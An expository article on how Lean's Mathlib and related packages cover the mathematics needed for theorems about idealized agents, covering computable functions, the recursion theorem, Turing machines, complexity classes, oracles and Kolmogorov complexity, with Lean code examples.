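# How far Lean's Mathlib and related libraries cover the mathematics of agent theory

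## Lean, Mathlib and what theorems about agents require

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a form that a machine can check step by step. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, according to the *About* page of the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO). He and Sebastian Ullrich founded this non-profit in July 2023, and it works on developing Lean. Mathematicians who use Lean mostly build on Mathlib, a shared library that a community of users has been writing since 2017. Formalizing a theorem means writing it, and everything it refers to, in a system like Lean.

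That last condition is hard to meet for theorems about idealized agents. They draw on computability, logic, probability and game theory, often in a single sentence, and someone has to define each of the notions involved in Lean before anyone can use a machine to search for a proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

The short file below needs no library. It defines an optimal action, then states and proves that any two optimal actions have the same utility.

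```lean
def Optimal (A : Type) (u : A → Nat) (a : A) : Prop :=
  ∀ b : A, u b ≤ u a

theorem optimal_same_utility (A : Type) (u : A → Nat) (a b : A)
    (ha : Optimal A u a) (hb : Optimal A u b) : u a = u b :=
  Nat.le_antisymm (hb a) (ha b)
```

In the definition, `A` is any collection of actions and `u` gives each action a utility, here a natural number. Action `a` is optimal when every action `b` has utility at most `u a`. The theorem is that if two actions `a` and `b` are both optimal, then `u a = u b`. The assumptions that they are optimal are named `ha` and `hb`. The last line is the proof. Because `b` is optimal, `hb a` gives `u a ≤ u b`, and because `a` is optimal, `ha b` gives `u b ≤ u a`. `Nat.le_antisymm`, a lemma that comes with Lean, turns the two inequalities into an equation.

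Lean processes a file one command at a time. *Elaboration and Compilation*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes how a parser turns the text into a syntax tree, and an elaborator fills in what the author left implicit and translates the result into a much simpler core language. The kernel, a small program, then checks that the translation obeys the core language's rules. Definitions and theorems that pass can be used by later commands. If the author deletes the definition of `Optimal`, Lean therefore rejects the statement of the theorem that uses it, however good the proof is. Definitions also depend on other definitions, so defining an agent that reasons about programs requires a definition of a program, which requires others in turn.

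Authors write most Lean proofs with tactics, which are commands that search for a proof or assemble it. Each tactic has to produce a proof in the core language for the kernel to check, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, according to the Lean reference manual. Likewise, an AI system can find a proof by any method without threatening soundness, because the kernel still checks the result. The guide *What is the kernel?* adds that the kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own version and check exported proofs independently.

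The kernel has had bugs, however. A point release on 28 July 2026 fixed one that let a malicious program "prove" any statement, including a false one. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Ramana Kumar discovered the bug, and it worked even against comparator, a tool that builds a suspect proof in isolation and checks it again. The reference also lists a separate kernel bug whose bogus proof got past nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. The danger is slight for mathematics that people write in good faith but greater for machine output. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones. The practical safeguard is to run several checkers that are unlikely to share a bug.

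A missing proof need not stop work. If the author replaces the last line of the example with `sorry`, Lean accepts the theorem with a warning, and later theorems can use it. Lean treats the gap as an axiom, an assumption without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, so it also reveals gaps in earlier theorems. A development without such gaps is called sorry-free. A missing definition has no equally harmless placeholder. Lean allows `sorry` as the body of a definition, but a theorem about an unspecified `Optimal` doesn't establish anything about best actions.

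The kernel also cannot check whether a definition is the right one. If the example had `u a ≤ u b` by mistake, `Optimal` would pick out the worst actions, but the theorem would still be true and its proof would need only a small change. Only a person who knows what `Optimal` should mean can catch that error, and Mathlib's review process exists largely to catch such errors.

### Mathlib and the packages around it

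*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Mathlib had 1.9 million lines of code and about 30 maintainers. Anyone may propose or review an addition, but a maintainer has to approve it, and the main branch contains no `sorry`. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* put the number of open proposals at just under 2,000 in September 2025.

Reviewers give non-trivial definitions the most attention because Lean can confirm "that you have defined something, but not that you have defined what you intended", as the Lean community's *Mathlib's values* puts it. They expect a new definition to come with lemmas that use it, partly because those lemmas are evidence that the definition means what it should. They also ask for generality. Mathlib's calculus works over the p-adic numbers as well as the real numbers, its manifolds can be infinite-dimensional,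 and its theorems assume as little as possible. In return, the maintainers promise to keep accepted code working indefinitely as Lean and the rest of the library change.

This policy probably keeps some agent theory out of Mathlib. According to the contribution guide, it matters whether mathematics departments teach or study the material and whether it falls within the maintainers' interests. A Markov kernel, which assigns a probability distribution to each input in a measurable way, clearly qualifies. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their simplicity, probably does not, but it can be defined in a separate repository. The guide suggests this for work that is outside the maintainers' expertise or needs to be done quickly, and gives combinatorial game theory as an example.

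AI systems cannot simply fill Mathlib's gaps either. According to the guide in March 2026, AI-written code missed the library's standard "by a large margin". That assessment may be out of date, but it was about generality and fit with the rest of the library, which require different skills from finding proofs. Many reviewers will also only spend time on work by human authors, according to Lean community guidance. AI-written code therefore tends to end up in separate packages.

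A separate package that builds on Mathlib has its own owners, its own standards and its own version of Mathlib. Lean's build tool, Lake, records the exact version of every package a project uses in a manifest, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lake* explains. Pinning versions this way keeps old work usable, because a new version of Lean comes out every month, Mathlib's contributors constantly rename and generalize things, and code for one version may not compile with the next. It also isolates packages from one another. A project uses a single version of each dependency, so if one package defines computable environments on last year's Mathlib and another proves martingale theorems on this month's, someone has to update the older one before a proof can use both. Baanen and colleagues warn that projects that fall too far behind may never be able to contribute their results back.

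Reservoir, the public index of Lean packages, gives an idea of how common this is. In a copy from mid-November 2026, Mathlib was on a release candidate of the newest Lean version, 4.36. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of open problems stated in Lean, was building on 4.33.1, and a companion to an analysis textbook was on a release candidate of 4.29. Five of the ten packages under "newly created" did not build. A listing also does not certify the mathematics. Reservoir's *inclusion criteria* require a public GitHub repository with a manifest, an open licence and at least two stars from GitHub users, and no one reviews the definitions.

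CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library, depends on Mathlib. In *CSLib*, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) say they want it to be for computer science what Mathlib is for mathematics. They note that many models of computation have never had a formal treatment, and that most existing treatments are in isolated repositories. Some of what they plan, such as the theory of systems that move from state to state by labelled transitions, falls outside Mathlib's natural scope.

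CSLib also differs from Mathlib in giving priority to definitions that Lean can execute (Henson and Montesi, 2026, *Computer Science as Infrastructure*). Mathlib makes almost no effort to provide them. For example, Mathlib characterizes an infinite type as one that cannot be put in one-to-one correspondence with any finite set. CSLib adds a version that includes a function for producing an element outside any given finite set, and connects it to Mathlib's. Under either policy, a library can define computable functions and prove theorems about them, even if Lean cannot run the definitions. Automated tests help keep CSLib compatible with Mathlib, and in mid-November both used the same Lean version.

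Other libraries have followed. The Lean FRO lists StatLib for statistics and EconLib for economic theory, both from June 2026, and Tau Ceti from July. In Tau Ceti, AI systems write and review the Lean code while people control the roadmap.

### What theorems about agents need

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized agents, which are systems that receive observations, form beliefs and choose actions, and are defined precisely enough to prove theorems about. Ordinary decision theory also studies such agents, but usually treats them as separate from the world they act on. Agent foundations largely studies what happens when that separation fails. An agent may have to reason about its own future reasoning, about an environment that contains it, or about another agent that is reasoning about it. It may also have to hold beliefs about mathematical statements it has not had time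 to prove. Researchers often assume these agents have unlimited computing power, because self-reference remains difficult even then.

The table lists six representative results. For each one, it shows what a formalizer needs to state the result and what else the usual proof needs.

| Result | Needed to state it | Needed to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both cooperate. | Programs with access to code; provability in a formal theory, or the modal logic GL, in which the box means "provable"; the Prisoner's Dilemma | Self-referential fixed points; Löb's theorem |
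| AIXI's estimates of its future reward converge to the true values along the history that it produces. | Partial recursive functions (those that some program computes, perhaps without always halting); Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program for an output); Markov kernels; probability over infinite histories | Martingale convergence or a related theorem |
| Logical induction: a computable procedure can price mathematical sentences so that no efficient trader with bounded losses makes unbounded gains. | Sentences and proofs of a formal theory; polynomial-time computation | Brouwer's fixed-point theorem |
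| Reflective oracles: some oracle answers questions about the outputs of random programs that may themselves consult it. | Probabilistic Turing machines with an oracle | Compactness of the space of oracles; a fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps |
| In a finite Markov decision process (MDP) with discounted rewards, one fixed rule for choosing actions is optimal from every state. | States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards; policies; expected discounted reward | Banach's fixed-point theorem |
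| In MDPs with suitable symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions keep options open. | The same, with permutations of states and an exact sense of "most" | A counting argument over the permutations |

The MDP results need the least from a library, since finite sums and a standard theorem of analysis cover much of the mathematics. The AIXI result needs the most varied material. Its environments are programs, while its convergence claim belongs to measure theory, so a formalizer needs both subjects and proofs that connect them, for instance a proof that an environment given by a program yields a probability distribution of the kind the convergence theorem requires. A library can contain every notion a result uses and still lack these connecting proofs.

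A library can cover a notion at one of four grades. At the lowest, it has no definition, and anyone who wants to state a theorem must write one first. At the second, it has only a definition, so theorems can be stated, but each proof has to start from that definition, and there are few proved consequences to show that the definition is sound. `Optimal` was at this grade until the second half of the example added a first basic lemma. At the third, the library also has basic lemmas, so people can cite known facts in their proofs, much as mathematicians do. At the highest, it also has the main theorems. For `Optimal`, an obvious one would be that every finite, non-empty set of actions has an optimal member.

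How easily a result can be used also depends on where it has been formalized. A result in Mathlib is ready to import, and reviewers have vetted its definitions. Using one from a separate Lean package requires resolving any version differences and reading the definitions carefully. A result may also be in another proof assistant's library. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs held 4.8 million lines and the Mizar library 3.7 million by the count of Baanen and colleagues, both well above Mathlib's total at the time. Lean cannot import such proofs directly, but they show that a formalization is feasible and provide a detailed plan for rewriting it in Lean.

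### The limit on machine proof

Some people who want AI provers (systems that write formal proofs) to work on agent foundations suspect that the provers are already strong enough and that the libraries hold them back. A recent result in number theory supports the first suspicion and counts against the second. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with the AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November.

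*黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that the statement Alpöge proved matches a definition already in Mathlib, so nobody had to argue about whether the machine had proved the right thing. Most conjectures about agents lack this advantage. The proof depends directly on Mathlib alone but is about eight times as long as Mathlib was at the start of the year, so most of its lemmas must have been new. If a prover can supply missing lemmas on that scale, their absence from a library may make a proof slower and more expensive without preventing it.

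Missing definitions are then the more likely obstacle. Most definitions are short and a machine can write those too, but Lean's kernel cannot confirm that they are the intended ones. The obstacle might also lie outside the libraries. Researchers may not agree on the precise statement of a conjecture about agents, or may not have given such conjectures to a prover. If definitions are the limit, provers should start to succeed on agent theorems soon after someone supplies reviewed definitions. But if provers fail on statements whose notions Mathlib already covers well, the problem is with the provers or the conjectures, and a larger library will not fix it.

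## Computable functions and Turing machines

Four of the six results in the first section's table are about programs. In these results, agents read each other's programs, treat programs as hypotheses about the world, or run programs with access to an oracle. Stating the results in Lean requires a definition of a program and of what it computes.

Mathlib includes both computable functions and Turing machines. Textbooks usually define a computable function as one that some Turing machine computes, but expressing even a simple algorithm as a Turing machine takes a lot of tedious encoding. Carneiro's *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (2018) instead starts from Kleene's recursive functions, which are built from a few operations on natural numbers. His code goes from the first definition to a proof that the halting problem is undecidable in about 3,300 lines, and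 it is still the core of Mathlib's computability theory.

### Primitive recursive functions and encodings

A primitive recursive function is one that a program can compute using only loops whose length it fixes before they start. Mathlib's definition begins with four functions on the natural numbers: the constant zero, the successor `n + 1`, and two functions that extract the first and second parts of a pair. Three rules build new functions from old ones. Pairing combines two outputs, composition feeds one function's output into another, and primitive recursion runs a loop. One given function, `start`, supplies the value at 0, and another, `step`, computes each later value from the one before it:

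```
loop(a, 0)     = start(a)
loop(a, k + 1) = step(a, k, loop(a, k))
```

Addition, for example, comes from letting `start(a)` be `a` and letting `step` add one to its last argument.

Textbook definitions allow functions of any number of arguments, but Carneiro allows only one and packs several numbers into it with a pairing function. This function sends `(a, b)` to `b² + a` if `a < b` and to `a² + a + b` otherwise. The pair `(2, 3)` becomes 11, and every natural number stands for exactly one pair. Using a single argument makes composition much simpler to state. Carneiro also proved that his definition agrees with the textbook one. To do so, he had to build the pairing function and its inverse, which involves a square root, from the textbook operations.

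Agents work with lists of observations and actions, so the definition of a primitive recursive function must cover more than natural numbers. Mathlib gives each suitable type a function `encode` into the natural numbers and a function `decode` back, which fails on numbers that encode nothing. A function between two such types is primitive recursive if the corresponding function on their encodings is. Lean builds the encoding of a pair or a list automatically from the encodings of its parts, so that different proofs use the same one.

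That uniformity matters because a bad encoding can make an undecidable problem decidable. As Carneiro points out, if halting programs had even numbers and all others had odd numbers, the halting problem would be trivial. Mathlib's `Primcodable` condition requires that decoding a number and encoding the result again be a primitive recursive operation. The even-odd encoding can still meet this condition, because decoding and re-encoding can leave every number unchanged. Only the convention of using the standard encoding excludes it, so readers of a computability theorem about a new type of agent should check which encoding it uses.

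### Programs that may never halt

In Lean's logic every function returns a value on every input, but a program may run forever. Carneiro handles this with a type called `Part`. An element of `Part ℕ` consists of a proposition, which one can read as "this computation halts", and a function that turns any proof of the proposition into a natural number. Lean's simpler `Option` type also allows for a missing value, but a program can always check whether the value is present. A program may have no way to check this for `Part`, just as no general method can determine whether a computation will halt. In Mathlib, `ℕ →. ℕ` denotes the type of partial functions, which take a natural number and return an element of `Part ℕ`.

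Adding unbounded search to the rules for primitive recursive functions gives the partial recursive functions, which Mathlib calls `Partrec`. Given a function `f` and an input `a`, the search tries `n = 0, 1, 2, …` and returns the first `n` for which `f(a, n) = 0`. The search never ends if there is no such `n`, or if `f` fails to halt on an earlier `n`. A partial recursive function that is total, meaning it halts on every input, is `Computable`. The Ackermann function is computable but grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

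### Program codes and the universal evaluator

`Partrec` is a property of functions, but an agent that reads source code needs the program itself. Mathlib represents programs as elements of the type `Nat.Partrec.Code`. This type has eight constructors, one for each basic function and each rule, and every natural number is the code of exactly one program. The function `eval` takes a program and an input and returns the output as an element of `Part ℕ`. A function is partial recursive exactly when it is `eval c` for some program `c`.

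It takes more work to show that `eval` is itself partial recursive, so that a single program can run all the others. Carneiro first defines `evaln`, which also takes a fuel value `k` and returns no result if the fuel is insufficient. For fixed `k` and `c`, `evaln` can only succeed on inputs from 0 to `k`, so a finite list holds all its results. Each list depends only on lists for less fuel or for smaller parts of the program, which makes `evaln` primitive recursive. A program can compute `eval c n` by searching for the first `k` at which `evaln` succeeds. Every partial recursive function can therefore be computed with only one unbounded search, which is Kleene's normal form theorem.

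The universal evaluator also solves a problem with conditionals. Suppose an agent should simulate its opponent if `n = 0` and otherwise defect at once. The obvious definition by primitive recursion on `n` evaluates the first case before the second, so the agent hangs whenever the simulation does, even if `n = 1`. Carneiro's solution chooses between the codes of the two branches, which are numbers, and then runs only the chosen one.

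With `evaln`, a program can also run two others in parallel by giving both more and more fuel until one halts. Carneiro uses this to prove Post's theorem, which says that a program can decide membership in a set exactly when both the set and its complement are recursively enumerable. A set is recursively enumerable if some program halts on exactly its members.

### A program that knows its own source

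Kleene's recursion theorem lets a programmer assume that a program has access to its own source code. In Mathlib's version, for any partial recursive function `F` that takes a program and a number, there is a program `c` such that running `c` on any `n` gives `F(c, n)`.

The proof needs an operation that Mathlib calls `curry`, which takes a program and a number `m` and returns the program with `m` fixed as its first input. Carneiro first shows that every computable transformation `f` of programs has a fixed point, meaning a program `c` that computes the same function as `f(c)`:

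1. Let `G` be a program that takes `x` and `n`, runs program number `x` on its own number `x`, treats the output as a program, and runs that on `n`. Such a `G` exists because of the universal evaluator.
2. Let `H` be a program that takes `x` and returns `f(curry(G, x))`.
3. Let `c` be `curry(G, H)`. On input `n`, `c` runs `H` on `H`, which returns `f(curry(G, H))`, or `f(c)`. It then runs `f(c)` on `n`.

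The recursion theorem follows from taking `f` to be the transformation that maps each program `c` to a program that computes `F(c, n)` on input `n`. A fixed point `c` of `f` then computes `F(c, n)` on input `n` as well.

The following example uses the theorem to obtain a player for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The player takes the opponent's code number as input and outputs 1 for "cooperate" or 0 for "defect". It cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

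```lean
import Mathlib
open Nat.Partrec

def mirror (c : Code) (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  if n = Encodable.encode c then 1 else 0

theorem exists_mirror (h : Computable₂ mirror) :
    ∃ c : Code, Code.eval c = fun n => Part.some (mirror c n) :=
  Code.fixed_point₂ h.partrec₂
```

`mirror` compares the opponent's number `n` with the number of a program `c`. Here `c` is an ordinary argument, so the definition does not refer to itself. The theorem gives a program `c` that behaves as `mirror` does when its program argument is `c` itself. `fixed_point₂` is Mathlib's name for the recursion theorem. The assumption `h`, that `mirror` is a computable function of its two arguments, still needs a proof.

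Two copies of this player cooperate, but it defects against a program that differs by one harmless instruction. A better player would cooperate with every program that behaves as it does. Rice's theorem, which Mathlib also contains, rules that out. Suppose a computable test on source code depends only on what a program computes, and that program `p` passes while program `q` fails. By the recursion theorem, some program `c` applies the test to its own source, then behaves like `q` if it passed and like `p` if it failed. Either way, `c` computes the same function as a program with the opposite test result, which contradicts the assumption that the test depends only on what a program computes. So every program passes such a test, or every program fails it.

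The undecidability of the halting problem is a special case of Rice's theorem. Whether a program halts on input 0 depends only on the function it computes, and some programs halt on 0 while others don't, so no computable test can tell them apart. The proof assumes that such a test exists and constructs a program that runs the test on its own code, then loops forever if the result is "halts" and halts otherwise.

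An agent therefore cannot decide what an arbitrary opponent will do. It can still search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, as the programs in the first row of the table do. Formalizing this search in Lean also requires a definition of provability, which `Partrec` and `Code` do not supply.

### Turing machines and the missing equivalence

Mathlib's *Turing machines* page describes three machine languages of increasing convenience. At each step, a `TM0` machine either writes a symbol on its tape or moves along it. `TM1` adds structured instructions such as branches, and `TM2` replaces the tape with several stacks. A fourth definition, `FinTM2`, requires a `TM2` machine to have finitely many stacks, instruction labels and internal states.

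These choices do not affect which functions a machine can compute, but they can make a definition unsuitable for other purposes. The busy beaver problem concerns how long a small machine can run before it halts, and by convention these machines write and move in a single step. *Formal Conjectures*, the collection of open problems, therefore has its own variant, documented in Google DeepMind's *Turing Machines, Busy Beaver version*.

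Mathlib can turn any partial recursive function into a Turing machine. Carneiro (2020) announced the construction on the Lean community's chat, in *Turing machines*. It first translates the function into a simpler language, whose programs take and return lists of numbers, and then compiles that into a `TM2` machine that stores numbers in binary. The definition allowed infinitely many states, so it was not obvious at first that this was a genuine Turing machine. A later addition to the library, *feat(computability/tm_to_partrec): prove finiteness*, proved that finitely many are enough.

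The converse, that every function a Turing machine computes is recursive, was missing. Carneiro noted in 2020 that he had not done it and expected it to be much easier. Without it, Mathlib's theorem about the halting problem ruled out a partial recursive solution but did not formally rule out a Turing machine that solves it. Six years later the full equivalence appeared as a challenge on Lean's website, in Morrison, in *General recursive equals Turing computable*. In Lean the statement is short:

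```lean
theorem turing_recursive_equiv (f : ℕ → ℕ) :
    Computable f ↔ Nonempty (TM2Computable encodeNat encodeNat f)
```

An element of `TM2Computable encodeNat encodeNat f` is a machine together with a proof that it computes `f` on numbers in binary, and `Nonempty` means that at least one such element exists. The proof from left to right compiles a program for `f` into a machine and checks that the machine reads and writes binary numbers in the agreed format.

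The right-to-left proof has to simulate the machine. The machine's configuration consists of its current instruction label, internal state and stack contents, which a number can encode. Because the machine's program is finite, moving from one configuration to the next is primitive recursive, and so is running the machine for `t` steps. An unbounded search finds the first `t` at which the machine has halted, and decoding the output stack gives `f(n)`. `FinTM2` requires a finite alphabet only for the input stack, although its documentation describes every stack as finite. The argument still works because a machine with finitely many instructions and states can push only finitely many different symbols.

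Morrison's page lists three AI-assisted solutions, the first two from 22 June 2026 and the third from 1 July. It describes the converse as absent from Mathlib and records no merge. Solutions to posted challenges do not enter the library automatically, so formalizers should search the current version before proving the theorem again. The missing piece was a proof, since both sides of the equivalence already had reviewed definitions and provers could start from a one-line statement.

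### Running time and complexity classes

Computability puts no limit on running time, so some theorems about agents need a stronger notion. In logical induction, for example, the traders must compute their trades in polynomial time. Mathlib's *Computable functions* page defines `TM2ComputableInPolyTime`, which consists of a machine, a polynomial, and a proof that the machine produces the right output within the number of steps the polynomial gives for the input's length. One step may include several pushes and pops, which changes the step count by at most a constant factor.

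In a mid-2026 copy of that page, the file proves polynomial-time computability only for the identity function. There is no lemma that composing two polynomial-time functions gives another, which almost any argument about efficient algorithms needs. Running time therefore gets the grade "definition only".

Carneiro intended his theory of recursive functions as groundwork for complexity theory, but it does not fill the gap. He designed the compiled Turing machines to run in polynomial time but has not proved that they do, and in 2020 he was unsure how best to express clocks inside the proofs. He also estimated that his encoding of lists grows roughly double exponentially. This does not matter for computability, but it makes the length of an encoded list useless as a measure of input size. The fuel in `evaln` does not measure time either, because it drops only in recursions and searches.

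CSLib, the computer science library, offers a lighter method. Barrett and colleagues describe a type `TimeM`, which pairs each result with a count of operations. The programmer marks the operations to include, and Lean adds up the marks. They state that merge sort sorts a list of length `n` with at most `n⌈log₂ n⌉` comparisons. But if the programmer forgets a mark, the algorithm looks faster than it is, and Lean still accepts the result. The method also can't prove that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain amount of time.

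By August 2026 CSLib also had Turing machines with time bounds. In September, *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026) reported that neither Mathlib nor CSLib defines a complexity class, such as P or NP. Neither has a completeness theorem, which identifies a problem as among the hardest in its class, or a reduction (a translation of one problem into another) with a resource bound. Mathlib does have reductions by computable functions (*Strong reducibility and degrees*), but these may take any amount of time.

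Writing down P would take only a few lines, given a polynomial-time predicate. The difficulty is in proving anything about it, because each proof has to track the running time of a concrete machine. A group that verified Turing machines in Rocq, another proof assistant, concluded after some 19,000 lines that the model is unworkable for this purpose, Senellart and Gnatenko report. They found two Lean packages that define complexity classes, one of them their own:

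| | Complexitylib | Senellart and Gnatenko's library |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Turing machines with several tapes | Logical formulas about finite structures |
| Classes | 29, including P, NP and PSPACE | 14 with completeness theorems, including P, NP and PSPACE |
| Completeness theorems for concrete problems | 3 | 73 |
| Lines of its own needed for the Cook–Levin theorem | 29,693 | 6,262 |
| Time hierarchy theorem | Proved | Cannot be stated |

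The Cook–Levin theorem says that deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable is NP-complete. Senellart and Gnatenko's proof is shorter because their library defines NP without referring to running time. This works because, by Fagin's theorem, a property of finite structures is in NP exactly when a sentence of the form "there exist relations such that…" can express it. For example, a graph is bipartite if there is a set of vertices such that every edge has exactly one end in it. Because the library has no running times, it cannot express the time hierarchy theorem, which says that more time lets machines solve more problems.

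That probably makes Complexitylib the better starting point for agent theory. Logical induction needs a list of all polynomial-time traders, and the usual way to build one is to pair each program with a clock that stops it. Both packages would need extending to cover the complexity of finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating. The relevant complexity class, PPAD, consists of search problems, while most theorems in these libraries concern yes-or-no questions.

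Senellart and Gnatenko also left out several projects that advertise machine-checked complexity theorems. Some of the main theorems had missing proofs. Others were vacuous because their statements reduced to `True` or relied on classes that were unexplained axioms.

### Computing with an oracle

An oracle is a source of answers that a program can consult but need not be able to compute. Mathlib's *Oracle computability* page defines `RecursiveIn O`, where `O` is a set of functions, by adding to the definition of partial recursive functions a rule that makes every function in `O` available. The file also proves useful basic lemmas. For example, the functions recursive in the empty set of oracles are the partial recursive functions, and if every oracle in `O` is recursive in `O'`, then so is every function recursive in `O`.

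A function `f` is Turing reducible to `g` if some program computes `f` with `g` as its oracle. Two functions that are reducible to each other have the same Turing degree, which measures how uncomputable they are. Mathlib's *Turing degrees* page defines these notions for partial functions, which led to an argument in February 2026. Park (2026), in *Oracle Computability Theory*, objected that the definition was wrong because an oracle should answer every question and the usual theory covers only total functions. With partial functions, the degrees have a different structure.

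Park believed, however, that the definition gives the correct relation between total functions. Carneiro wanted to keep it for its generality, and Tanner Duve, who has also worked on this part of the library, thought the problem was mainly the name. Duve proposed renaming the general relation so that "Turing reducible" could refer only to total functions, and Park conceded the point. The definition's generality therefore doesn't affect a theorem about two particular total oracles. But a statement about every Turing degree covers more in Mathlib than in a textbook, and a prover could prove or refute it without anyone noticing the difference.

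Mathlib's file on oracle computability also has no counterpart to `Code`. It defines which functions an oracle program can compute, but has no type of oracle programs and no universal evaluator for them. Two separate developments have both. Park's includes a proof of the Kleene–Post theorem, that some Turing degrees are incomparable. *Foundations of Algorithmic Randomness and Computability*, by Duve and Roth, describes a Lean development with numbered oracle programs, a universal evaluator and the jump, which turns an oracle into the halting problem for programs that use it. Their development also includes a proof that any two degrees have a least upper bound.

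The library's design is one obstacle to a merge, since oracle programs would duplicate much of the existing code for ordinary programs. Redefining a partial recursive function as one that is recursive in the empty set of oracles would avoid the duplication, but Duve expects that to require a large rewrite.

### Why computability proofs are laborious

Most papers about agents describe an algorithm and call it computable without further argument. In Lean, computability has to be proved, even for a function that Lean can run. Lean labels some definitions `noncomputable`, but the label applies to the definition, not the function it defines. The same function can have two definitions, only one of which Lean can run. Since the two can be proved equal in Lean, any predicate on functions that holds for one also holds for the other.

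In *by decide implies Computable*, Kjos-Hanssen (2024) tried to get around this with an axiom that, roughly, makes `f` `Computable` whenever Lean has a procedure for deciding whether `f(x) = y`. Daniel Weber replied that Lean can always decide whether two natural numbers are equal, so the axiom would make every function on the natural numbers computable. In Lean's usual classical logic, that contradicts the halting theorem.

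The available way to prove a function computable is to build it from parts already proved computable in Mathlib. The proof for `mirror` takes a line or two. It uses the facts that encoding a program, comparing two numbers, and the constants 1 and 0 are all computable, and that choosing between two computable results by a computable test is too. For a planning agent that searches a tree of future observations and actions, the proof has to cover every loop and list operation in the same way. Any missing lemma has to be proved first. Kjos-Hanssen found a lemma about conditionals for primitive recursive functions but not for computable ones, and had to prove the computable version.

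The difficulty grows when programs transform other programs. Mathlib's proofs that operations preserve primitive recursion often build the relevant programs internally, where other proofs cannot access them. Proving that a program could carry out the same transformation on codes then requires repeating the construction. Park's development avoids this by defining every such program explicitly. Carneiro replied that Mathlib already handles most functions on codes in a suitable form, and that the exceptions date from before the library defined `Code`.

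A tactic could prove the routine cases. Carneiro thinks such a tactic could prove that any concrete function is computable, but it would in effect have to compile all of Lean into partial recursive functions. Yannick Forster, who helped write a similar tactic for Coq (now called Rocq), said that it worked reasonably well and that a Lean version would be a major project. Alternatively, an AI prover could write these proofs. They are long, but each step follows the structure of the algorithm, and the definition of `Computable` is not in dispute.

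### What each layer provides for agent theory

The table grades Mathlib's coverage as of mid-to-late 2026, using the four grades from the first section.

| Layer | Coverage in Mathlib | Where agent theory needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial recursive functions, codes, universal evaluator | Main theorems proved | Environments given by programs; Kolmogorov complexity; agents that read source code |
| Recursion theorem | Main theorem proved | Agents that know their own source |
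| Turing machines | Basic lemmas, and compilation from recursive functions | Definitions that refer to a particular kind of machine |
| Running time | Definition only | Traders in logical induction; versions of AIXI with a time limit |
| Complexity classes | No definition | Hardness of finding equilibria |
| Oracle computation | Definition with basic lemmas | Reflective oracles; the question of how uncomputable AIXI is |

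Reflective oracles need randomness, which none of these layers has, because both the programs and the oracle's answers may be random. One way to add it is to give each program a second oracle, an infinite sequence of coin flips, and put a probability distribution on the sequences. Duve and Roth's development could supply the programs, since its evaluator already accepts several oracles at once, and Mathlib's measure theory could supply the distribution. Someone would still have to prove that the set of coin-flip sequences on which a program halts with a given output is measurable, so that its probability is defined.

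## Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

An agent that treats programs as hypotheses about the world needs a rule for weighing them before it has any data. AIXI and related theoretical agents give shorter programs more weight. Mathlib's recursive functions can serve as the programs, but proving a theorem about such an agent also requires an exact measure of simplicity and a way to turn that measure into probabilities.

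The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure independently in the 1960s (Lauermann 2021, *A Formalization of Kolmogorov Complexity in Synthetic Computability Theory*). Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic information theory* gives the example of a 64-bit string that can be described as "32 repetitions of '01'". Most strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves.

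### Plain complexity

A machine, in this theory, is a partial recursive function `V` that takes one binary string, the program, and outputs another if it halts. The plain complexity `C_V(x)` is the length of the shortest program `p` with `V(p) = x`. One way to write this in Lean is:

```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def plainC (V : List Bool →. List Bool) (x : List Bool) : ENat :=
  ⨅ (p : List Bool) (_ : x ∈ V p), (p.length : ENat)

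def OptimalMachine (U : List Bool →. List Bool) : Prop :=
  Partrec U ∧ ∀ V : List Bool →. List Bool, Partrec V →
    ∃ c : ℕ, ∀ x, plainC U x ≤ plainC V x + c
```

`ENat` is the type of natural numbers with infinity added, and `⨅` takes the smallest value, which is infinity if no program outputs `x`. A machine `U` is optimal if its complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Because `∃ c` comes before `∀ x`, the same constant must work for every string.

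By the invariance theorem, an optimal machine exists. To prove this, we number all machines `V₀, V₁, V₂, …` and let `U` run `Vᵢ` on `p` when the program for `U` is `i` ones, a zero and then `p`. The universal evaluator from the previous section makes `U` partial recursive. Any program for `Vᵢ` becomes a program for `U` that is `i + 1` bits longer, so `C_U(x)` is at most `C_Vᵢ(x) + i + 1`. The complexities on any two optimal machines therefore differ by at most a constant, and authors usually fix one and write `C(x)`.

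`C(x)` is at most the length of `x` plus a constant, because a machine can simply copy its input. Few strings have complexity much below their length. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 programs shorter than 7 bits, and each outputs at most one string, so at most 127 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings have complexity below 7. By the same count, for every length `n`, some `n`-bit string has complexity at least `n`.

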